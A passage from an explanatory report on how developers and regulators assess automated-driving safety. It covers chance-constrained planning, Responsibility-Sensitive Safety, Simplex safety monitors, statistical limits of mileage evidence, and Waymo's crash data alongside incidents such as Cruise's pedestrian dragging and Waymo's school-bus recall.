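where k depends on ε and on the assumed distribution of the errors. For a normal distribution, k is 3.09, so the planner treats the obstacle as 33.8 metres away. A Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom also looks like a bell, but very large errors are far more common. With the same standard deviation of 2 metres, it gives a k of 5.90 and a distance of 28.2 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within these distances from about 63 and 56 km/h.

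The planner can also avoid choosing a distribution. *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints* (2020) requires the limit to hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance. Engineers call such a collection of distributions an ambiguity set. The factor becomes

k = √((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 31.6 for 1 in 1,000. The margin is then 63 metres, more than the distance to the obstacle, so the car can't move forward at all.

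| Assumption about the errors | Distance used at a 5% limit | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 36.7 m | 35.3 m | 33.8 m |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 37.3 m | 34.8 m | 28.2 m |
| Any distribution with this mean and variance | 31.3 m | 20.1 m | None |

At 5%, the t distribution allows a slightly smaller margin than the normal one, because more of its errors are also close to zero. The choice between the two matters only for very rare errors, on which developers have the least data. If errors were normal, one as large as the t distribution's margin of 11.8 metres would occur about once in 540 million measurements. Finding even one in test logs would therefore be strong evidence against that assumption, but finding none among a few hundred errors would tell developers very little. *U-OBCA* (2026) uses a narrower ambiguity set, based on the Wasserstein distance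 between distributions. This avoids the extreme margins, but the developer then has to justify the size of the set.

The accuracy of the stated standard deviation matters as much as the shape of the distribution. If the true standard deviation is 3 metres instead of the stated 2, the margin calculated from a normal distribution is too small in about 2% of cases, 20 times the limit. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) study this problem in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, using a small robot that drives among simulated pedestrians. They argue that a limit on collision probability is meaningful only if the uncertainty estimates used to calculate that probability are calibrated.

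Overstating the uncertainty is also dangerous. The vehicle may freeze because no path meets the limit, or it may accept a dangerous path because spreading the pedestrian's possible positions over a wider area lowers the calculated probability of a collision. Serfling and colleagues call this second problem probability dilution. Suppose a collision occurs if a pedestrian is inside a two-metre square around the car, and the best estimate puts him at its centre. With a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction, the probability of a collision is 47%. With 26 metres, it falls below 1 in 1,000, and the planner accepts a path straight through the pedestrian's most likely position.

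The period a risk limit covers also matters. Serfling and colleagues apply their limit at each time step, so a plan with 50 steps and a limit of 1 in 1,000 per step could have a total risk of nearly 5%. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) instead sets a limit for the whole plan and divides it among the steps.

A chance constraint's biggest weakness is that it covers only objects the planner knows about. If the car fails to detect 1% of obstacles and hits all of those, the total risk is about 1.1% even if the planner keeps the risk at 0.1% for the rest. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) therefore treats failed detections as a separate problem and uses the probability of detecting a hazard from each position. Few proofs do anything similar. According to *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*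 (2025), a review of safety guarantees for machines controlled by software, most describe the model of the machine in much more detail than what its sensors must detect.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which replaces probabilities with rules of conduct. Under RSS, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. A car that obeys these rules should never cause a crash, though other drivers can still crash into it.

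The first rule becomes a minimum distance. The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate B, while the rear car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The rear car therefore needs a gap of

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. For two cars at 72 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 29 metres.

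When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. This is enough because every dangerous situation begins at the minimum distance, which by definition leaves room to stop. The car can check each neighbour separately and follow the strictest result.

The proof depends on the front car never braking harder than B. Raising B to 10 m/s² increases the gap to 34 metres, and assuming the front car could stop instantly increases it to 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, since a car that prepares for everything would block traffic.

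*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows how hard it is to know these values. A driver may have fitted better tyres or brakes to the car ahead, while the automated car's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. Slopes and curves also reduce the braking force available. If ice limits the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the gap in the example grows to more than 95 metres.

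They also found a case that the original proof doesn't cover. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can manage only 5, again at 72 km/h and with no acceleration during the response time. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero because the car would stop well before the lorry. But the lorry slows first, so the car would hit it unless the gap were at least 1.7 metres. Koopman and colleagues correct the formula for this.

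Dividing the operational design domain into small parts, such as dry level roads or icy hills, each with strict limits, avoids using the worst values everywhere. The proof holds within each part, but it remains uncertain whether the car has recognised which part it is in. If the car mistakes a wet road for a dry one, the proof may not hold.

RSS doesn't solve the problem of missed detections either. Its formula uses the distance and speed of the car ahead, so the rule can't be applied if perception misses that car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, with at least two independent systems to detect each object. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) suggests adding a safety margin when an object is detected but its distance is uncertain. In the 40-metre example, RSS would then have to use 33.8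 or 28.2 metres, so even a rule without probabilities depends on a tail assumption.

### A simpler system that can overrule the network

Runtime assurance lets a complex system drive while a simpler one, which engineers can verify, checks its actions. In the classic version, called Simplex, a switch hands control to the simple system when a safety condition fails. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) bases this condition on the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distance. The switch returns control to the complex system once the gap is comfortably safe again.

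The simple system needs its own view of the road, or it will miss whatever the network misses. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that uses a geometric method to find obstacles in lidar data. It guarantees to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least

y = kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers objects over 50 centimetres tall at 40 metres, but a person lying on the road, perhaps 30 centimetres high, only within 20 metres. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the guaranteed range.

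In Perception Simplex, the safety system can only brake to a full stop, and it does so even for obstacles beside the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues add two-way communication. The safety system sends the planner the constraint its plan violates and requests a new plan, then brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. The network sends the safety system the lane positions, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away.

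Safety engineers normally keep a network's outputs out of the system that checks it. Bansal and colleagues prove that if the checking system uses the network's lane information, the car still avoids a collision when only the network's obstacle detection fails. The proof assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors, and lane detection that doesn't depend on obstacle detection.

That last condition requires only that neither function uses the other's output. In the tested network, TransFuser++, both functions rely on the same camera and lidar data, so a fault in processing that data could affect both. If the network missed an obstacle and misplaced the lane boundary, the new design might only release the throttle where Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues show this higher risk in their own equations, although they also write that faulty lane detection introduces no new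 failure modes.

They tested the design in CARLA by making the network ignore an obstacle, with ten runs for each combination of system and obstacle position.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

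The improvement from one completed route to seven is probably real, even with so few runs. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, because zero in ten runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%. The runs also took place in clear daylight on roads that were empty apart from the obstacle, so the case for safety depends mainly on the proof. In a separate test with a planner that accepts constraints, the car finished 29 of 39 routes. TransFuser++ can't accept constraints, so nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one vehicle.

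### Why stopping can be dangerous

An ADS that can't continue safely has to bring the vehicle to a lower-risk condition, usually a stop. In May 2026, UN drafters changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of their text, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new wording is more accurate because a stop may reduce the risk without minimising it.

Suppose a car stops on a road where traffic travels at 100 km/h, just after a bend that limits visibility to 80 metres. A driver behind who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop and would hit the car at roughly 64 km/h. If the car had kept rolling at 60 km/h towards the next lay-by, the same driver would have needed a gap of only 27 metres to slow to its speed without hitting it. Stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing has similar problems, and a stopped car can block an ambulance.

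However, a car can pull into a lay-by only if it can find one and see that it's free. A car that has lost most of its perception may have no better option than to brake in its lane. Developers therefore need several fallbacks, matched to what still works, and a separate sensor for the simplest one. They also have to limit false alarms, since each unnecessary stop creates the danger described above.

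The regulations are still vague about this. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE pointed out that the draft UN text required no report when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way to the stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the text didn't define an unsafe place either, so a manufacturer could count a stop just after a bend as a successful fallback. In September, Britain listed further open questions, including how to assess the risk of a stop and what the system must do afterwards.

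### End-to-end and vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are end-to-end systems that also take written or spoken instructions and can describe in words what they are doing.

If the single model in an end-to-end system has no intermediate outputs, much of the evidence discussed so far is unavailable. Without a list of objects, nobody can measure how often the model misses a stop sign or how far it misplaces a pedestrian. A chance constraint lacks the standard deviation it needs, and RSS lacks the distance it needs unless another system measures it. After a crash, investigators can't easily tell whether the model failed to recognise a pedestrian or recognised her and made a bad decision. Developers can still test how the car behaves, so the safety case has to rely much more on simulations and driving records.

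Many end-to-end models produce intermediate outputs, such as the objects and lanes that TransFuser++ reports. But a correct object list doesn't show that the model used it when deciding how to drive. The same applies to written explanations. If a model writes that it's slowing down for a pedestrian, engineers can remove the pedestrian from the simulated scene and check whether the car still slows down. This would test one explanation in one scene, so they would have to repeat the test across many others.

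Passengers can also create a hazard by asking for something dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two argument templates developed from SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. One is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones, since a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. Both divide the claim by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. An instruction to reverse may be safe on an empty road but fatal if a child is behind the car.

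To fill in the templates, analysts list what could go wrong in each situation and rate the risk. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", which describe what should happen after a safe instruction, but give them no risk rating. Leaving them unrated is a weakness, because an instruction is safe only if the model has perceived the scene correctly. "Keep going at this speed" is safe on a clear road but dangerous if the model has failed to detect a pedestrian. The templates clarify the argument's structure but don't specify acceptable error rates. Yu and colleagues leave the handling of uncertainty, ambiguous instructions and contradictory perception to future work.

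Developers have good reasons to want these models despite the lost evidence. An object list discards details that may matter, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder, while a model trained as a whole can learn to use them. Such a model can also respond more flexibly to unusual traffic, and it depends less on detailed maps, which makes expanding to a new city cheaper. Yu and colleagues report that vision-language-action models do well on CARLA's public driving benchmark, and argue that explanations help passengers feel safer. A separate object list also doesn't guarantee good driving, because a planner can choose badly even with perfect information.

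These arguments support using end-to-end models, but they don't replace the missing evidence. Simulator results show only that a model can drive well in simulation, and passengers can feel safer without being safer. A reasonable compromise is to train the model as a whole, keep the outputs that engineers can measure, and add an independent system that can brake. Bansal and colleagues' safety system suits this arrangement because it doesn't depend on how the network works, although its proof covers only stationary obstacles.

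According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's proposal to the UN working group, dated 2 October 2026, lists flexible driving and lower costs as benefits of end-to-end systems. The drawbacks it lists are limited insight into decisions and difficulty in reproducing behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. It suggests that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, and only then consider amendments. Until the group considers amendments, manufacturers will have to work out for themselves what evidence can replace the missing object list.

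## How can a developer show that rare, severe crashes are rare enough?

Every safety case, not just one for an end-to-end system, needs evidence from driving records and simulations. But severe crashes are rare even among human drivers. In the United States, roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so a test fleet can run for years without a death and still provide very little evidence that its fatal crashes are rare enough.

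### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet drives N miles and nobody dies. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of such a record is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λN).

The 95% upper limit is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit on the rate is about

3/N.

After 30 million miles without a death, the limit is 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

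In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The distance depends on the benchmark. It is 250 million miles for a rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which NHTSA estimated for 2024, and would be 272 million for a rate of 1.10. The European Union's indicative figure of one death per 500 million kilometres would require 1.5 billion kilometres.

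A good system can easily fail a test that requires it to drive 275 million miles without a death. A system with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing. The chance is 22% with half the human death rate and 74% with a tenth of it.

### Why an improvement takes billions of miles

To show that a system is better than human drivers, and not merely no worse, a developer has to separate two rates that may be close together. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

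n = λ₁ ((z₁ + z₂)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the system's true rate. The value z₁ = 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring an equal system better. The value z₂ = 0.842 gives a system that really is better an 80% chance of passing. If its death rate is 20% lower, n is about 11 billion miles.

So many miles are needed because deaths are rare and their number varies by chance. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better system 99. Chance alone moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Even estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

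Kalra and Paddock stress that even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release still holds, but it depends on the size of the improvement and on a fleet of 100 cars, both of which have since changed.

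### What earlier evidence can add

Before a driverless car carries passengers, its developer has inspected the design, run simulations and tested the car with safety drivers. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the miles the car has driven. However, an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. If the developer chooses a prior for convenience, that choice can account for most of the calculated confidence that the death rate is low enough.

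Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied it to automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The assessor might state only that the death rate has a probability θ of being no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then considers every distribution that agrees with this statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim that the rate is at most p. After N miles without a death, that distribution puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence in the claim is then

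P(λ ≤ p) = θe^(−εN) / (θe^(−εN) + (1 − θ)e^(−pN)).

For a claim of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a goal ten times stricter, 95% confidence requires these distances:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the prior evidence is enough to support the claim without any miles. The dispute is then about the prior, and someone has to explain why the engineering evidence justifies 90% rather than 80%, a difference that changes the required mileage by 83 million miles. The 50% row requires more miles than the simple bound because the bound is based on how unlikely the record would be if the claim were false, while the table gives the probability that the claim is true.

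A single death also causes a problem for the method. The least favourable distribution would then put θ at a rate of exactly zero, which the death has ruled out, so the confidence would fall to zero. Assessors avoid this by also stating the lowest rate they consider plausible.

### Old miles, new software

These calculations all assume that the rate stays constant. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles on one software version and 10 million on the next, without a death. The pooled miles give an upper limit of 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, while the new version's miles alone give a limit of 30. To use the lower figure, a developer has to argue that the update cannot have made the car worse, which is hard because of the retraining problem described earlier (new low-sun images may change behaviour in fog). If there is a 5% chance that the update introduced a serious fault, miles driven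 on the old version cannot reduce that chance.

Waymo pools data from every software and hardware version in its published crash statistics. It notes that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also pool versions and even manufacturers. These are good reasons to pool data when measuring a service's effect on traffic, but the pooled statistics provide little evidence about a newly released version, for which Waymo relies on its release criteria.

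Moving to a new city, like updating the car, makes earlier miles weaker evidence of safety, because the roads are different. Miles driven in Phoenix are good evidence of how the car handles wide, dry streets but weak evidence of how it handles steep hills or snow. Some of the evidence still applies, since the brakes and much of the detector's training are the same, but the developer has to say which parts.

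### Making rare events common in simulation

If a dangerous encounter occurs once in a million, ordinary simulation wastes nearly all of its time. Importance sampling makes the encounter frequent and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulator. With n runs, the estimated crash probability is

(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

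where c is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in one of every million passes along a street, and the simulator makes this happen in one of every ten. Each such run then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵. If 1,000 runs produce five crashes, all in the runs with the child, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, or one crash in 20 million passes. Simulation at natural frequencies would need about 100 million runs to produce those five crashes.

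The weights are accurate only if p is. If children run out ten times as often as the developer believes, the estimate is ten times too low. A poor choice of q can also cause an underestimate. If the simulator makes children run out often but leaves another cause of crashes rare, a thousand runs may not include that cause at all, and the result will look precise while leaving out most of the risk.

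Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most plausible crash. Software chooses small disturbances step by step, such as a change in a pedestrian's pace or an error in a distance measurement. It is rewarded for causing a crash and penalized for every disturbance that would be unlikely in reality. The search might find a crash in which a pedestrian hesitates and then walks on while the lidar misses her in two frames. Engineers can fix that weakness, but the method doesn't estimate the crash rate, and a search that finds no crash may have been too short.

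*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling. Most moments of a simulated drive have no bearing on whether a crash occurs, so the team removed them from the training data. The surrounding traffic learned when to make a hostile manoeuvre, and importance weights corrected the estimated crash rate for how often it did so. The team reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real car on closed tracks, with simulated traffic added around it.

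More recent work has focused on making simulated scenes more realistic and varied. In February 2026, Waymo presented a "world model", built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This makes it much easier to find out how a car would react to such scenes, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

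### Scenarios that nobody included

The overall crash rate is a sum over scenarios s:

crash rate = Σ (frequency of s) × P(crash | s).

A scenario missing from the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate, however many runs the developer adds. Suppose the simulator yields 0.5 severe crashes per 100 million miles, but it lacks a scenario that occurs once every 10 million miles and causes a severe crash half the time. That scenario adds 5 severe crashes per 100 million miles, so the true rate is eleven times the estimate. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it never samples a situation with q(x) = 0.

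Road data can at least indicate how much is missing. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 unusual encounters into types and finds that 12 types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of an unseen type is

(types seen once)/(encounters) = 12/10,000 = 0.12%.

Twelve of the 10,000 encounters in the log are of a type that does not appear among the other 9,999, so each of them would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the rest. Because 12 is such a small count, the true rate of surprises could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.2% through chance alone.

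If the fleet has 1,000 unusual encounters a day, the developer should expect roughly one of them to be of an unseen type. The estimate doesn't predict whether that encounter will be a man in a chicken costume or a fallen power line. It also depends on how finely people sort the encounters, since a single category called "animal" counts a dog and a loose horse as the same type. And it holds only while conditions stay the same. Once the service opens in a city with trams, the 12 singletons from the old city are no longer much use for estimating what is missing.

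### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. Engineers record how close each conflict came to a collision, for example as the shortest time to collision. They keep only the conflicts beyond some threshold u, and fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the amount y by which each one exceeds it:

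P(exceedance > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how fast exceedances become rarer, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose cars record 100 conflicts with a time to collision under one second in a million miles. A crash means using up that whole second, so y = 1. With σ = 0.15 seconds, the predicted crash rate depends enormously on ξ:

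| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 13 |
| +0.1 | 60 |

With 100 conflicts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish between these rows, even though the last row's prediction is about 350 times the first's. At ξ = −0.15, the formula gives a crash probability of zero. With 10,000 conflicts, the standard error falls to about 0.01 and the prediction becomes usable, if the assumptions hold.

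The method requires independent conflicts, stable conditions and a threshold far enough into the tail. It also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, which is doubtful for learned perception. Most of a driving system's near misses may come from braking slightly late for an object it has detected, while its worst crashes may come from failing to detect an object at all. Such a failure can lead to an impact at full speed with no conflict recorded beforehand, so extrapolating from late braking would miss these crashes. The method also predicts only collisions, so a developer needs a further model of impact speed and injury to estimate deaths.

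### Waymo's record

Waymo now has far more driverless miles than the test fleets of 2016. Its data hub lists 271.3 million through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Its crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles driven in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

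| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and include every crash in which another road user or object touched the car, regardless of fault. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

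The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, fell by only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, the difference was not statistically clear, with 9 crashes against an expected 13.

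Results for individual cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence of a reduction. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, and an average human fleet would have a 15% chance of having none.

The method has passed peer review. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, applied it to 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The reduction at junctions is still 96% with almost five times as many miles.

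### What the record cannot yet show for deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It counts them under "serious injury or worse", so a system that kills people but seldom injures them would not look safe. But three crashes in this category produce the same 95% reduction whether they killed three people or nobody.

The fleet has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. With no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would give an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the benchmark of 1.09. But there has been at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The limit counts deaths regardless of fault, so one death raises it to 1.75 and two raise it to 2.3.

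The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo has published separate fatal crash rates for human drivers on the streets it uses and plans to add the comparison to its hub.

Waymo may not have to wait very long to demonstrate an improvement. If its true death rate were 80% below the human rate of 1.09, it would have an 87% chance of recording two deaths or fewer over about 580 million miles, which would be enough to demonstrate one. The fleet added 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach that total in about a year and a half. An 80% improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a 20% improvement because the gap between Waymo's rate and the human rate is much larger. Nobody knows yet whether the reduction in injuries carries over to deaths.

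### Criticism and replies

The most important check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding.

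Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes of this kind in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. Their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, with a range of roughly 59% to 75% when accounting only for chance. Researchers' judgements about which crashes to count are subjective, but even if they should have counted twice as many, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The IIHS data contain no deaths, but this is weak evidence of safety because average human drivers would have had a 58% chance of the same result over 50 million miles.

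The two analyses differ on San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They measure different outcomes over different periods, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may also contribute. The human benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's cars have similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. IIHS used the whole urbanised area, where quieter suburbs may lower the human rate. Waymo's adjusted benchmark seems fairer for cars that drive mostly in dense districts, but its best result depends heavily on the adjustment.

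Another adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use this adjustment, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Some critics object to the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers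 of the newest cars. The newest cars usually have emergency braking, so the study is a good answer to the objection about braking, although Waymo took part in it. The large reduction in crashes at junctions also counts against that objection, because emergency braking mostly prevents rear-end crashes.

The three trillion miles Americans drive each year don't make Waymo's 183 injury crashes any less informative, because the uncertainty in the comparison comes almost entirely from the smaller group. Infobae is therefore mistaken when it also considers the comparison limited because Waymo's total mileage looks tiny beside the American total.

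Empty cars are a more serious concern, because Waymo's vehicles often drive without passengers and so have fewer people on board to be hurt. Waymo concedes that this explains part of the benefit, but notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. The airbag data don't cover serious injuries, where an empty seat could matter more. The comparison also doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis drive more at night than other cars do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

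According to Infobae, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. He is right that an injury rate does not include a car blocking a fire engine. Counts from the raw federal reports, however, can overstate the danger. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but many reports of this kind describe trivial contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the reported collisions with vehicles or objects, any change in either vehicle's speed was less than one mile per hour.

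*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports IIHS president David Harkey's conclusion that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. In June 2025, NHTSA brought its reporting threshold closer to that of the police, which should make future comparisons easier. But no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, so IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other operator.

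## Which unusual conditions have driverless services handled badly, and what followed?

Crash rates leave out most of the problems that driverless services have had in unusual conditions, because a car that blocks an ambulance or drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody. The worst exception was in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise said in its recall report that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which the car was designed to clear the lane. The car misperceived the situation, but it also followed a requirement that suits a minor scrape and is disastrous when someone is under the car. Cruise changed the software so that its cars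 would stay where they were after such a crash. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, cites the case as an example of how quickly one incident can derail a company.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars in Austin stopped for the buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a rule to get out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding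 the bus up, and moved off to let it through.

This was a planning fault, since the cars had already slowed or stopped for the buses. The old rule and the new prediction method could each have passed its own tests, because the fault appeared only when they worked together. It affected all 3,067 cars with the software, and driving more miles on the earlier version could not have revealed it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. Engineers found the cause in October, after these events had become more frequent, and Waymo installed the corrected software across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

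Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the correction. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the cars involved in November may not have had the update yet, but every car had it by 1 December. When a Senate committee held a hearing on automated vehicles in February 2026, the count was at least 24 in a year, according to a CBS News figure cited in SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the senators that the company was evaluating every event and had already made many changes to its software.

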